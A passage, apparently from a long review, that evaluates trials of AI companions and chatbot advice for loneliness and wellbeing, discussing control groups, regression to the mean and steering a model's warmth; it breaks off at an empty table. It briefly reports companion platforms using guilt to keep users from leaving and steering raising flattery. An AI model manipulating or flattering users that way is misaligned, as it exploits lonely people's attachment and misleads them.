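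### Whether warmth is a placebo or the treatment

CT-152's developers had a theory of which parts of their app should work, so they could build a sham by replacing the faces with shapes and leaving out the lessons. An AI companion has no such obvious part to remove. If it helps lonely people by being warm and making them feel heard, a sham without warmth lacks the treatment itself.

Whether a chatbot's warmth counts as a placebo depends partly on what the trial is testing. Warmth is incidental in a trial of CBT exercises, and researchers would want both groups to have it, but it is much of what a companion offers.

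Whether the benefit of warmth is a placebo effect also depends on how warmth helps. Schaeuffele and colleagues discuss it as a way of strengthening expectations, and cite a video experiment in which a therapist who was both warm and competent raised people's expectations the most. If a warm chatbot helps only because it persuades users that they will get better, the benefit is a placebo effect. But warmth may also help someone who expects nothing. A lonely man who thinks chatbots are silly might still feel less alone after an hour of friendly conversation, just as he might after an hour with a talkative neighbour. That would not be a placebo effect. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary warmth and expectation separately.

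An invented example shows how much the choice of sham matters. Suppose that companion users improve by 5 points on a loneliness scale. Of these, 2 points come from natural recovery and regression to the mean, 1 from expectation, 1.5 from warmth and 0.5 from the companion's advice. If the parts add up, the companion beats no treatment by 3 points. Against a cold chatbot that gives the same advice and raises the same expectations, its advantage is 1.5 points. Against an equally warm chatbot that gives no advice, it is 0.5 points. A newspaper could report the last result as proof that companions barely work, even though users improved by 3 points more than they would have with no treatment.

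The cold chatbot would also be hard to present as a companion. People who had signed up for friendly conversation would soon notice the lack of warmth, and many would be disappointed. Making the sham colder to isolate the effect of warmth would therefore make the groups' expectations less equal. CT-152's sham had less of this problem because users had no particular reason to expect a memory exercise for depression to involve faces.

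Lutz and Ayearst, who have advised several companies on shams, use a similar argument against demanding them for every digital treatment. They write that an app often works through engagement and the user's bond with it, which are "difficult to subtract without dismantling the intervention itself". Shams also take money and months of work that small companies could spend on making their products more accessible. If regulators insist on shams, companies that do careful research may struggle to reach patients while unregulated apps spread. For low-risk tools, Lutz and Ayearst would give more weight to engagement and to lasting benefit in everyday use, though they do not oppose sham trials in general.

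Gallegos and colleagues had argued the opposite a few months earlier, writing that for prescription apps "a sham app should be expected". They cited reSET-O, an app for opioid addiction that the FDA authorised after a trial comparing it with usual treatment. Its apparent benefit might have come from having any app at all, which would matter to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe that particular one.

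Lutz and Ayearst's weakest argument is that patients "do not experience placebo-adjusted effect sizes" but do notice whether their sleep or symptoms improve. Patients notice the improvement without knowing what caused it. In the CT-152 trial, 45% of the people given the sham app, which had them practise remembering shapes, had a meaningful improvement in their depression. That improvement was welcome, but it was not a reason to prescribe the shape exercise.

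Their objections about cost and warmth are stronger, especially for companions. But these are objections to shams, and they don't justify testing an app without a control group. A researcher who can't build a convincing sham companion can still randomly assign people to the companion or to another activity, and state which parts of the experience the two share.

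## Companion chats and loneliness, from minutes to weeks

Several research teams have compared AI companions with other activities to see whether companions reduce loneliness. People feel less lonely just after talking to a friendly chatbot, but in two trials, one lasting two weeks and the other three, daily users ended up about as lonely as people who kept a diary or played word games. A third trial, with severely lonely students, found a lasting benefit, though its control group makes the result hard to interpret.

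### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence for immediate relief. In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 601 people recruited online to spend 15 minutes on one of five activities. Some talked to Jessie, a GPT-3 chatbot instructed to be creative and very talkative. Others exchanged messages with another participant, browsed YouTube, or sat alone without a device. The fifth group also talked to Jessie, but the researchers had told them that Jessie was a person.

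Participants rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale, using three statements such as "I feel left out". A later experiment with 1,381 people compared three chatbots that used the newer GPT-4: a caring companion, an assistant that helped with any topic but showed no emotion, and one that helped only with arithmetic, unit conversion and basic grammar.

| Activity for 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
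|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion (GPT-3) | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Same companion, believed to be human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Human stranger | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Sitting alone | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |
| Companion (GPT-4) | 492 | 36.3 | 27.5 | −8.7 |
| Unemotional assistant | 441 | 35.8 | 33.7 | −2.1 |
| Limited chatbot | 448 | 36.6 | 37.1 | +0.5 |

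The groups in the first experiment were too small to support De Freitas and colleagues' conclusions that the companion relieved loneliness as much as a human stranger did and more than YouTube did. The companion and the stranger differed by only 0.3 points, but the reported statistics imply an uncertainty of nearly 7 points in either direction. Loneliness fell significantly with the companion and not quite significantly with YouTube, but the 3.7-point difference between those two changes is not significant.

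The comparison with sitting alone is clearer, but it overstates the companion's benefit. The gap is 11.7 points, and 4.9 of those are due to people becoming lonelier while they sat alone without a phone or a book. Few lonely people spend an evening that way, so this group is a poor guide to how users would have felt without the app.

Loneliness fell most among people who thought Jessie was human, but this is weak evidence that believing in a human listener helps. The researchers analysed only the 37% of that group who believed the story, and the software had also moved people into the group when no human partner appeared within a minute. Random assignment therefore no longer made the group comparable with the others. Its members also started out lonelier, so regression to the mean could have lowered their scores more.

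The second experiment is much stronger. Loneliness barely changed among people who used the limited chatbot, so natural recovery and answering the same questions twice had little effect over 15 minutes. The companion reduced loneliness by 9.2 points more than the limited chatbot and 6.6 points more than the unemotional assistant. De Freitas and colleagues report the 9.2-point difference as an effect size of 0.50, calculated by dividing it by the spread of individual changes. Dividing by the spread of people's scores gives about 0.3.

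### Feeling heard

People who talked to the companion also felt more heard. They rated statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes" at 71 out of 100 on average, compared with 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited chatbot. In a statistical analysis, feeling heard accounted for more of the companion's advantage than how competently the chatbot handled the conversation.

That analysis can't establish that feeling heard caused the relief, because participants gave these ratings after the chat, and those who already felt better may have rated the chatbot more generously. The same may be true of the Therabot users' ratings of their bond with Therabot.

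The assistant also resembles the cold sham companion discussed earlier and has the same drawbacks. It displayed "Processing your request, please wait" where the companion displayed "Jessie is writing", and it labelled each message as the product of an AI system. Its users got less warmth, a more formal conversation and constant reminders that they were using a machine. Any of these could have contributed to the 6.6-point difference.

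A lonely person might also feel better from putting feelings into words or being distracted. The *Journal of Consumer Research* version of the paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), concludes that neither alone explains the companion's effect. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's account of a seminar by De Freitas, reports that the companion reduced loneliness more than journaling, which also involves putting feelings into words.

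### What participants could guess

De Freitas and colleagues did not test whether participants had guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Participants did know that the subject was loneliness. In the comparison of three chatbots, the researchers excluded anyone who failed to identify loneliness, rather than joint pain or nutritional advice, as the topic of the questions. A person who answers questions about loneliness, spends 15 minutes with a kind chatbot and then answers the same questions again can easily work out which answer would please the researchers.

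In another experiment with 713 people, the researchers asked about loneliness only after the chat. The companion group averaged 25.6 and the limited-chatbot group 36.9, a difference of 11.3 points. Participants had given no earlier answer, so a wish to show improvement can't explain the result. They could still have guessed the purpose when they saw the loneliness questions, but the guess could only have affected their answers from that point.

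Expectancy is harder to dismiss. De Freitas and colleagues asked another 246 people to imagine a week of daily chats and predict their loneliness before and after each one. They predicted an average drop of 4.4 points per chat, about three quarters of the 5.9 points that actual users reported. People can therefore predict most of the reported drop without talking to the chatbot. The effect could still be real, because people may be good at predicting what a friendly conversation does for them. In the first experiment, people also felt less lonely after using the companion than they had expected to, which would be odd if their expectations had produced all of the relief.

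### A week of daily chats

The actual users took part in a week-long trial in April 2024. De Freitas and colleagues assigned 406 people to talk for 15 minutes a day to a GPT-4 version of Jessie that remembered earlier conversations. These people answered loneliness questions before and after each chat. Another 420 people had no chats and answered the same questions once a day.

Loneliness fell after the chat on each of the seven days, from an average of 36.6 to 30.7. The after-chat scores were about 5 points lower than the control group's, an effect size of a little under 0.2. That difference was significant on four of the days.

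But the control group also became less lonely, by about 1.4 points a day. In a commentary on the trial, UX Tigers estimates that this group's loneliness fell 10 points in total, and credits the chatbot with only the additional 7 points its users improved. Even 7 points is a generous estimate, because users gave their last score directly after a chat.

De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people in the control group may have experienced the daily questions as caring. People also tend to report more distress the first time they are asked, an effect Anvari and colleagues measured, and this could explain part of the fall in loneliness. But loneliness kept falling after the second day, from 37.1 on day two to 33.1 on day five. Perhaps people also grew bored with the questions and answered them less thoughtfully. Regression to the mean is an unlikely cause, since the researchers did not select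 people for loneliness.

Loneliness scores from *before* each chat averaged 36.6, and the reported differences imply that the control group averaged about 36. So after a day without the chatbot, its users were about as lonely as people who had never talked to it. The benefit could have lasted for some hours, but there is no sign that it built up over the week.

The researchers now describe the finding more narrowly. The 2024 working paper concluded that companions "can indeed reduce loneliness" over a day and over a week. In the later version, as quoted by Stanford Social Innovation Review, the same sentence refers to "momentary feelings of loneliness". De Freitas (2026) writes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the benefits "do not accumulate across sessions".

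Dropout leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. In the chatbot group, 23% of people left before the end, compared with 14% of the control group. The chatbot group's daily task took about 20 minutes, while the control group's took less than a minute and a half. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to leave, the results from those who stayed would overstate its benefit. The results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts and when they matched the two groups on demographics, though demographics are weak predictors of who enjoys talking to a chatbot.

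### Two weeks with a chatbot, a fellow student or a diary

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested whether the relief adds up over two weeks. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities, according to the university's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). One group texted a first-year student they didn't know, one texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and one wrote a single sentence about their day. All three used the messaging app Discord. The students filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, before the trial and on day 15.

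Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports reductions of about 9% with a human partner and about 2% with either the chatbot or the diary.

A before-and-after study would be especially misleading with new students. They have just left their friends and family, and many will make new friends within weeks whatever app they use. In the Flourish trial, loneliness fell by 2% in both the Sam group and the diary group as the term went on. Without a control group, Li and colleagues could have mistaken this adaptation for a benefit of Sam. There is also no sign that Sam kept students from getting worse, as Kai seems to have done in the Israeli trial, because the diary group improved just as much.

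Sam's tie with a one-sentence diary is a weaker result than Fido's tie with a self-help book. The diary took very little effort, whereas students in both texting groups exchanged eight to ten messages a day. If conversation with Sam had a lasting effect on loneliness, the students who texted Sam should have done better than those who kept the diary.

The trial could still have missed a small benefit. With about 99 students in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of about 0.4. Adjusting for starting scores would lower that to about 0.24 if first and last scores correlated at 0.8. Petrova (2026) also notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the average student rarely felt deeply isolated at the start, so there was little loneliness to relieve.

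Chatting with Sam seems to have eased students' bad feelings without making them feel more connected. They reported less negative mood after using the chatbot than the diary group did after writing. Metko, in a summary of the trial, adds that positive mood and perceived isolation, like loneliness, improved only in the group that texted a person.

### Objections to the comparison with a human

De Freitas fairly objects that students with a human partner had met that person briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. The partner was also at the same university, so the student might run into them again. The trial therefore doesn't show that text from a human works better than identical text from a machine.

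The prospect of a real friendship may well have been part of the benefit. Petrova reports that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end, and that a fellow student can offer things a chatbot can't, such as an invitation to a study group. These advantages matter to a university deciding whether to pair its new students with each other or give them a chatbot, but they matter less to somebody who wants to know whether an AI's words comfort people as much as a human's.

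De Freitas also objects that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A companion that remembered them might have done better. But in the week-long trial by De Freitas and colleagues, Jessie did remember, and the relief still didn't build up.

These two objections apply to different parts of the result. The meeting in the laboratory may have exaggerated the advantage of a human partner, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot did no better than the diary. The chatbot's lack of memory could explain that, but only if memory matters more over two weeks than it seems to over one.

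Li's explanation is that people also need to give support. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students expressed much less towards Sam than towards each other. "You never have the chance to give something back," Li said of chatbots. The idea is plausible but untested, because the researchers didn't vary how much support students could give. Companies could try to give users that chance by designing companions that seem to need care. In an audit De Freitas describes, all five companion platforms examined already used emotional appeals to stop users from leaving, including guilt about neglecting the companion. He considers this a form of manipulation that can keep users attached without helping them.

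Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, cautions that university students have many chances to meet people, and that a chatbot might do more for isolated groups such as elderly adults. An elderly man who lives alone may have no fellow student to text, so the diary is the more relevant comparison for him. Sam showed no lasting benefit over the diary, but that result came from students who had other company.

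### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested Replika, the companion that the thirty students in the earlier survey credited with stopping a suicide attempt. They randomly assigned 183 people from an online sample to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Both groups sent in time-stamped screenshots, received the same bonuses for taking part regularly, and had two interviews with a researcher about their social lives. If the routine or the researcher's interest made people feel better, it should have done so in both groups.

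The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a broader measure of satisfaction with friends, family and community, in the surveys after one, two and three weeks. People in both groups did their tasks an average of 6.6 days a week, so lack of use can't explain the result.

The researchers analysed the 155 people who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with word games. A trial of that size would reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.45 or more. The trial makes a large benefit or harm unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. The participants hadn't chosen Replika, and the researchers had asked them not to tell it anything sensitive, which might have kept some from confiding in it.

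Replika users reported a stronger wish for company than word-game players on days 7 and 14, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5. By day 21 there was no significant difference. Guingrich and Graziano call this a desire to connect socially, but statements such as "I want or need company right now" could equally express an unmet need. The score would rise whether a companion encouraged people to seek out friends or left them wanting better company. Chance may also have contributed to the result, since there were about eighteen comparisons between the groups over the three weeks.

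In the same trial, Replika users who saw the chatbot as more human-like were much more likely to say that it had helped their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends (correlations of 0.61 to 0.71). Yet they didn't score significantly differently on the social health questionnaire, which covers those same relationships without mentioning Replika. They may have noticed a benefit that the questionnaire didn't measure. Or, like the participants in Gilbert's experiments, they may have credited an apparently well-meaning agent with something it hadn't done.

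Enthusiasm for the chatbots did not last long in either trial. Among those who answered a survey four weeks after the first trial ended, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using it, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing. In Li's trial, according to Metko, the share of students who kept writing to their human partner in the following week was more than double the share who kept writing to Sam.

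### Severely lonely students

Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo found a much more favourable result with Replika in China. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports that they randomly divided 120 college students with severe loneliness into two groups. After one, three and five months, the Replika group was significantly less lonely than the control group. It also had less social anxiety and more confidence in social situations.

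Because the researchers chose students for being severely lonely, both groups should have improved anyway. Suppose students' loneliness scores average 45 on a scale from 20 to 80, with a standard deviation of 10, and scores a few months apart correlate at 0.7. Students who score 60 or more would average about 64. Months later, regression to the mean alone would bring their average down to about 59, a drop of nearly 6 points. Random assignment removes this drop from the comparison between the groups, but not from the improvement within the Replika group.

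The difference between the groups depends on what the control group received. Its students attended mental-health events and had access to counselling, both in person and online, and the researchers encouraged teachers to pay attention to their psychological needs. In principle, this is a stronger control than a waiting list, but students who never used the counselling may have received little more than untreated students would.

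The Replika group, by contrast, followed a detailed plan in which students regularly told the chatbot how they felt, had deep conversations with it, completed psychological assessments and got help with their studies. Replika's advantage could have come from its companionship, the structure of the plan or the academic help. A fairer control group would have followed an equally demanding plan with a diary or a fellow student.

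Hedrih points out that participants probably knew which group was the experimental one, and suggests that awareness of being studied might explain the results. But both groups knew they were in a study, so participants' expectations are a likelier source of bias, although they would have to last for five months.

The result may still reflect a real benefit for very lonely people, who have more to gain than Li's students did. According to Sasin, De Freitas and colleagues similarly found that the companion helped lonelier people more. But regression to the mean produces the same pattern. In their comparison of three chatbots, the reported figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between loneliness before and after the 15 minutes. A person who started 30 points above average would then be expected to drop by about 6 points even with the limited chatbot. To show that lonelier people benefit more,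 researchers need to find that the gap between the companion and control groups widens as initial loneliness rises.

### Whether relief can leave loneliness unchanged

A daily chat can give a person relief they notice every evening without a trial detecting any change in their average loneliness. Suppose that each chat lowers the person's loneliness by 6 points out of 100 for two hours, after which it returns to its usual level. Their average loneliness over 16 waking hours then falls by 0.75 points. With a standard deviation of 29, about the spread in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, that is an effect size of 0.03. A trial would need more than 20,000 people per group to detect it reliably.

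The questionnaires also measure different things. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt at that moment. Guingrich and Graziano used the 20-item UCLA scale, on which people rate how often each statement applies to them, from never to often. Its statements include "It is difficult for me to make friends", "My social relationships are superficial" and "I am no longer close to anyone". A pleasant conversation can make someone feel less left out for an hour, but it gives them little reason to change their answer to any of these items.

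Some statements on a loneliness scale become ambiguous once a person has an AI companion. A Replika user who reads "I have nobody to talk to" has to decide whether Replika counts as somebody. If users count it, their loneliness scores can fall without any change in their human relationships, and if they don't, the scale may miss comfort they get from the app.

Percentages from different versions of the scale are not comparable either. Someone who answers "rarely" to all 20 statements scores 40 if answers are scored from 1 to 4, but 20 if they are scored from 0 to 3, as in Guingrich and Graziano's trial. A 3.6-point improvement is a 9% reduction in the first case and an 18% reduction in the second. Li's 9% reduction for human texting is better than the 2% for the chatbot on the same scale, but it gives little idea of how much less lonely the students felt.

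Immediate relief doesn't reliably predict which activity will help in the long run. In the 15-minute experiment, a human stranger and an AI companion lowered loneliness by nearly the same amount. In the two-week trial, only the human partner lowered it. The strangers in the short experiment were online workers who would probably never meet again, while those in the longer trial were new students at the same university, who had time to become friends. Li compares the short-term effect of chatbots to candy, which makes people happy when they eat it but may harm them in large amounts. Her trial supports only the first half of that comparison, since students who talked to Sam every day did not become lonelier. A year-long survey by the same laboratory, which 404 Media also describes, suggests harm more strongly. It linked chatbot use to slightly greater loneliness later on, but did not randomly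 assign people to use chatbots.

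## Advice from AI on a problem, against a chat about hobbies

Unlike people who keep a diary or play a word game, people who use a companion have a conversation, and they often talk about what is troubling them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of discussing a problem from the effect of having a conversation by having everyone talk to the same AI and varying the subject. Two to three weeks later, people who had discussed a personal problem were no better off than people who had discussed a hobby.

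Most of the researchers work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population. Participants filled in questionnaires about their mood and wellbeing, chose health, careers or relationships as a subject, and answered questions about it, such as whether they had difficulty making friends. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models.

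In eight of the groups (2,046 people in all), the chatbot tried to help with a problem in the chosen area. The chatbot's instructions varied across these groups in whether they stressed safety, called for specific steps to take, or included personal information about the user. The ninth group (256 people) talked with the chatbot about a hobby or interest. Everyone repeated the questionnaires straight after the conversation. About 95% returned two to three weeks later, and there was no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

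### Why a chat about hobbies is a useful control

A short conversation with an AI can lift people's mood whatever they talk about. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people who had three five-minute chats on randomly assigned topics reported better momentary wellbeing than people who wrote journal entries. If researchers had compared advice from GPT-4o only with journaling, they could have mistaken this general lift for a benefit of the advice.

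Suppose people's wellbeing would change by N without any conversation, a pleasant chat adds P, and discussing a problem and getting advice adds a further A. The advice groups then change by N + P + A and the hobby group by N + P, so the difference between them is A. Comparing the advice groups with people who had no conversation would give P + A.

GPT-4o also made suggestions in the hobby chats, about 0.4 per exchange, so the researchers could later ask the hobby group whether they had followed any. The advice groups got suggestions more often, and their chatbot's messages were about 100 words longer on average. In half of these groups, the chatbot's instructions also described it as an expert in therapeutic skills. A therefore includes the effects of a more therapeutic manner and longer replies as well as the effects of discussing a personal subject. These effects could partly cancel out,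 for instance if good advice made people feel better but dwelling on the problem made them feel worse.

### Many followed the advice, but it brought no lasting advantage

At follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even among those with the most severe problems, the figure was 62%. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots strongly influence what people do.

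The percentages may exaggerate that influence. Nobody checked what participants had done, and some would have done what the AI advised anyway. For example, GPT-4o might tell a man to see a doctor about his back when he was already planning to go. If he goes, he can truthfully say he followed the advice, even though it didn't affect his decision.

People can think well of an adviser without being influenced by it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) compared charitable donations that people made after talking to an AI, after talking to another person, or without advice. Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. Deciding on a donation is a smaller matter than deciding about a career or a marriage, but the experiment had a group without advice, which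 the trial by Luettgau and colleagues lacked.

Luettgau and colleagues combined the questionnaires into a single wellbeing score, on which one point is roughly a standard deviation. Right after the conversation, the advice groups had gained 0.09 points less than the hobby group (interval 0.03 to 0.15). By follow-up the difference was 0.02 points, with an interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better for the advice groups.

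The paper describes a temporary boost in wellbeing after both kinds of conversation, so people who discussed a problem probably felt a little better than before, but less so than people who discussed a hobby. The abstract describes this early difference as personal advice having "temporarily reduced well-being", which is easy to misread as a fall from where people started. The difference is unsurprising, since a problem such as a strained marriage is less cheerful to discuss for 20 minutes than a hobby such as gardening.

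The lack of a difference at follow-up is much more informative than most null results in trials of therapy chatbots. The ChatMind trial did not rule out either chatbot being more than 2 points better than the other on the PHQ-9. In this trial, any average advantage of advice over a hobby chat is unlikely to exceed an effect size of 0.04, a fifth of a conventionally small effect. The trial could have detected even small differences between groups because it was large and each person's scores were very stable between measurements (correlations of at least 0.89).

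The hobby group also helps show whether the advice did harm. In every group, roughly 6% to 8% of people got noticeably worse on short scales of depression or anxiety between the first session and the follow-up. Because the rate was similar in the hobby group, most of this deterioration would probably have happened anyway, though without a control group a critic could have blamed the advice for harming about one person in 14. The advice could still have harmed a smaller number, because with only 256 people in the hobby group, the trial could reliably detect only an increase of about 5 percentage points or more.

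### Equal credit for advice on problems and on hobbies

At follow-up, the researchers asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" On average, the advice groups and the hobby group gave similar answers on a five-point scale. Within each group, people who said they had followed the advice rated it about one point higher than people who had not. Their wellbeing scores had also improved more:

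| Followers compared with non-followers | Personal advice | Hobby advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of whether the advice helped (five-point scale) | +1.00 (0.91 to 1.08) | +0.98 (0.76 to 1.19) |
| Change in wellbeing right after the chat | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | +0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) |
| Change in wellbeing at follow-up | +0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) | +0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

Three quarters of users followed the personal advice. They said it had helped, and their wellbeing had improved more than other users'. But people who took a chatbot's suggestions about their hobbies gave those just as much credit. If a developer had tested only the personal advice, the results would have looked like good evidence for it.

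Acting on almost any sensible suggestion may make people feel better. Someone who joins a pottery class might benefit as much as someone who talks to their manager about their workload. In that case, both groups were right to credit the advice, but neither needed to discuss a problem to benefit.

Alternatively, the advice may have done nothing, and people already about to improve may have been more likely to follow it. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people are ready to make changes in their lives and will gain 0.2 on the wellbeing score in the next few weeks whatever a chatbot tells them. The other 40 will stay the same. If 54 of the first group and 20 of the second follow the advice, the followers will gain an average of 0.15 and the non-followers 0.05. The gap of 0.10 is almost exactly what the trial found for personal advice, although in this example the advice has no effect on anyone.

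People who followed the advice did differ from those who didn't in other ways. In the advice groups, younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow what GPT-4o suggested. Among people who discussed their health, 73% followed the advice, compared with 65% of those who discussed their careers. Minor illnesses often clear up within three weeks, but problems like a dead-end job usually last longer. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either a problem or a hobby, but participants chose the type of problem and whether to follow the advice, so random assignment did not make followers and non-followers comparable.

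The timing is further evidence against crediting the advice with the whole gap. People who would later follow it had already improved more than the others on the questionnaires right after the chat, before they could have acted on anything. In the hobby group, this early gap was 0.13, most of the 0.17 at follow-up. In the advice groups, it was 0.05, a little under half of the later 0.11. Some people may have enjoyed the conversation more, which lifted their mood and made them more willing to try the chatbot's suggestions. A real benefit of acting on the advice could have replaced the early gap by follow-up, but the trial provides no evidence of that.

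Luettgau and colleagues also raise the possibility that some people tend to report both following advice and feeling better because they think the researchers expect it. This would affect the wellbeing questionnaires as well as the direct question.

The wording of the direct question may also have contributed. It asks about "the advice you followed", which makes little sense to a person who followed none. Such a person would probably give a low or neutral rating, which alone would create a gap between followers and non-followers. The gap would be similar in both groups because both were asked the same question. The followers' ratings were also out of proportion to their measured improvement. A full point is a large difference on a five-point scale, but their wellbeing at follow-up had improved by only about a tenth of a standard deviation more than other people's.

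The followers may still be right that the advice helped them, as may the Replika users who credited the app with their recovery, but the comparison between the randomly assigned groups limits how much personal advice can have helped. If suggestions about hobbies have no effect, the whole benefit of following personal advice should appear as a difference between the groups. About 76% of people in the advice groups followed the advice, and the advice groups' average advantage was at most about 0.04, so the average benefit to a follower could not be much more than 0.05. That is less than half of the 0.11 gap between followers and non-followers.

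If following hobby advice helps just as much, the upper limit on the benefit is much higher. The advice groups' only advantage would then be that an additional 16% of people followed the advice they were given, and a benefit of up to 0.25 per follower would fit the results. Both calculations assume that the two kinds of conversation had no other lasting effects. The trial is therefore consistent with a moderate benefit from following a chatbot's advice, but only if following hobby advice also helps.

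### A small advantage for personalised advice

In half of the advice groups, the chatbot was given participants' age and other demographic details, their questionnaire scores and their answers about the chosen area. In these groups, 77.7% said they had followed the advice, compared with 73.6% in the groups whose chatbot lacked this information. Their wellbeing at follow-up was also better by 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08). Unlike followers and non-followers, these groups were randomly assigned, so pre-existing motivation is unlikely to explain the differences between them.

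Even so, people who got personalised advice did no better than the hobby group, with an estimated difference of almost exactly zero (interval −0.06 to 0.06). Luettgau and colleagues think the personal information probably offset a small negative effect of discussing problems and did not make people better off than a casual chat would have.

The additional people who followed the advice can't explain the improvement in wellbeing. If following advice raised a person's wellbeing by 0.11, four more people in every hundred following it would raise the average by less than 0.005, a tenth of the difference. Perhaps personalised replies made people feel better understood. Chance is also a serious possibility, because the researchers tested three features of the chatbot on several outcomes, and the intervals for personalisation only narrowly exclude zero.

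*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, compared personalised and ordinary chatbots by having 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. Changes in how close people felt to the AI, and in how useful they found it, came more from repeated use than from personalisation. A company that gave its chatbot a memory and surveyed users before and after could easily credit the memory with closeness that would have developed without it.

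### A larger version, and the missing group

Luettgau and colleagues have since expanded the trial to 6,474 UK adults and added two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 3 Pro. About 75% to 79% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 55.4% of the hobby group, according to *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (山下, 2026), a Japanese news report. Wellbeing was again lower in the advice groups right after the chat, and the difference had again disappeared at follow-up. The wellbeing result held for all three models, according to *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a post on the Japanese personal website ぱふぅ家のホームページ. The original finding therefore does not seem to be specific to GPT-4o, which was more than a year old when the trial began.

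The larger trial still tested only one 20-minute conversation. A user who talks to a companion every evening might benefit more as it learns about their life, or might come to depend on it. The participants were also drawn from the general public, and many had little distress to relieve. Someone in the middle of a divorce could gain more from good advice than the average participant did, or suffer more from bad advice. To limit the risk of bad advice, the researchers used another AI model to screen GPT-4o's replies. In the original trial, it blocked potentially harmful messages to just under 1% of participants.

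Two of the researchers had ties to Limbic, the company whose therapy app did no better than a workbook. Limbic sells a specialised alternative to general chatbots, so a disappointing result for GPT-4o would not hurt its business. But participants were randomly assigned and answered the questionnaires themselves, so that interest could have had little effect on the main comparison.

The trial showed that AI advice improved people's wellbeing no more than a hobby chat did, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title, that advice "does not improve" wellbeing. The trial had no group without a conversation, so it could not measure N, the change that time alone would have brought. Both groups were back near their starting level at follow-up, which suggests that neither conversation had a large lasting effect. This evidence is stronger than it would be in a trial that admitted only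 depressed people, because participants not selected for distress should show little regression to the mean on average.

The comparison does not rule out a small effect from both conversations. If people's wellbeing would otherwise have fallen by 0.1 over those weeks in July, both conversations prevented a decline, as Kai seems to have done among Israeli students. If answering the same questionnaires for a third time raises scores by 0.1, which is plausible given the work of Anvari and colleagues, both conversations left people slightly worse off. A tenth group that only filled in the questionnaires could have distinguished these possibilities at little extra cost.

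## Month-long trials in which every group talks to an AI

Companion users talk to their chatbots for weeks or months, so the hobby-chat trial's finding about a single 20-minute conversation may not apply to them. Two four-week experiments published in 2025 randomised the kind of AI people talked to or the subject of their conversations, but neither included a group that used no AI. They can show whether a warmer chatbot or a more personal conversation makes a difference, but not whether talking to an AI for a month is better than not using one.

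### The same model, made warmer or colder

The larger experiment ran in Britain between April and June 2025. The researchers recruited 2,028 adults through Prolific, whose mix of age, gender and race matched the UK census. On weekdays, participants talked for five to ten minutes with Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that researchers can download and alter. Half were randomly assigned to discuss emotional topics, such as health, careers and relationships, and half to debate UK policy. The researchers also randomly varied whether the AI remembered earlier conversations and how much it acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user.

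The researchers varied this last quality, roughly warmth, by changing the model's internal calculations. A language model converts a conversation into long lists of numbers and transforms them through many layers before it picks each next word. The researchers trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a reply that sought a relationship with one that avoided it. Adding this vector to the model's own numbers at one layer made friendly and personal replies more likely, while subtracting it made replies more impersonal. They created five versions, from very cold to very warm, by subtracting all or half of the vector, leaving the model alone, or adding half or all of it.

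Users could not easily change the model's assigned manner by asking. In simulated chats, requests such as "talk to me like we're close friends" changed a strongly steered model's friendliness by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that had only written instructions. Steering also affected how readily the model flattered and agreed with users. Its score on a test of this tendency rose from 37% at the coldest setting the researchers tried to 89% at the warmest, though these settings were somewhat more extreme than those in the trial. Any effect of warmth may therefore be partly due to flattery.

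The cold versions are similar to the cold sham companion discussed earlier, which might disappoint people who had hoped for friendly conversation. Few people seem to have left for that reason here, since 91% of those who had at least one session completed the month, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

| Outcome | Comparison | Difference | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
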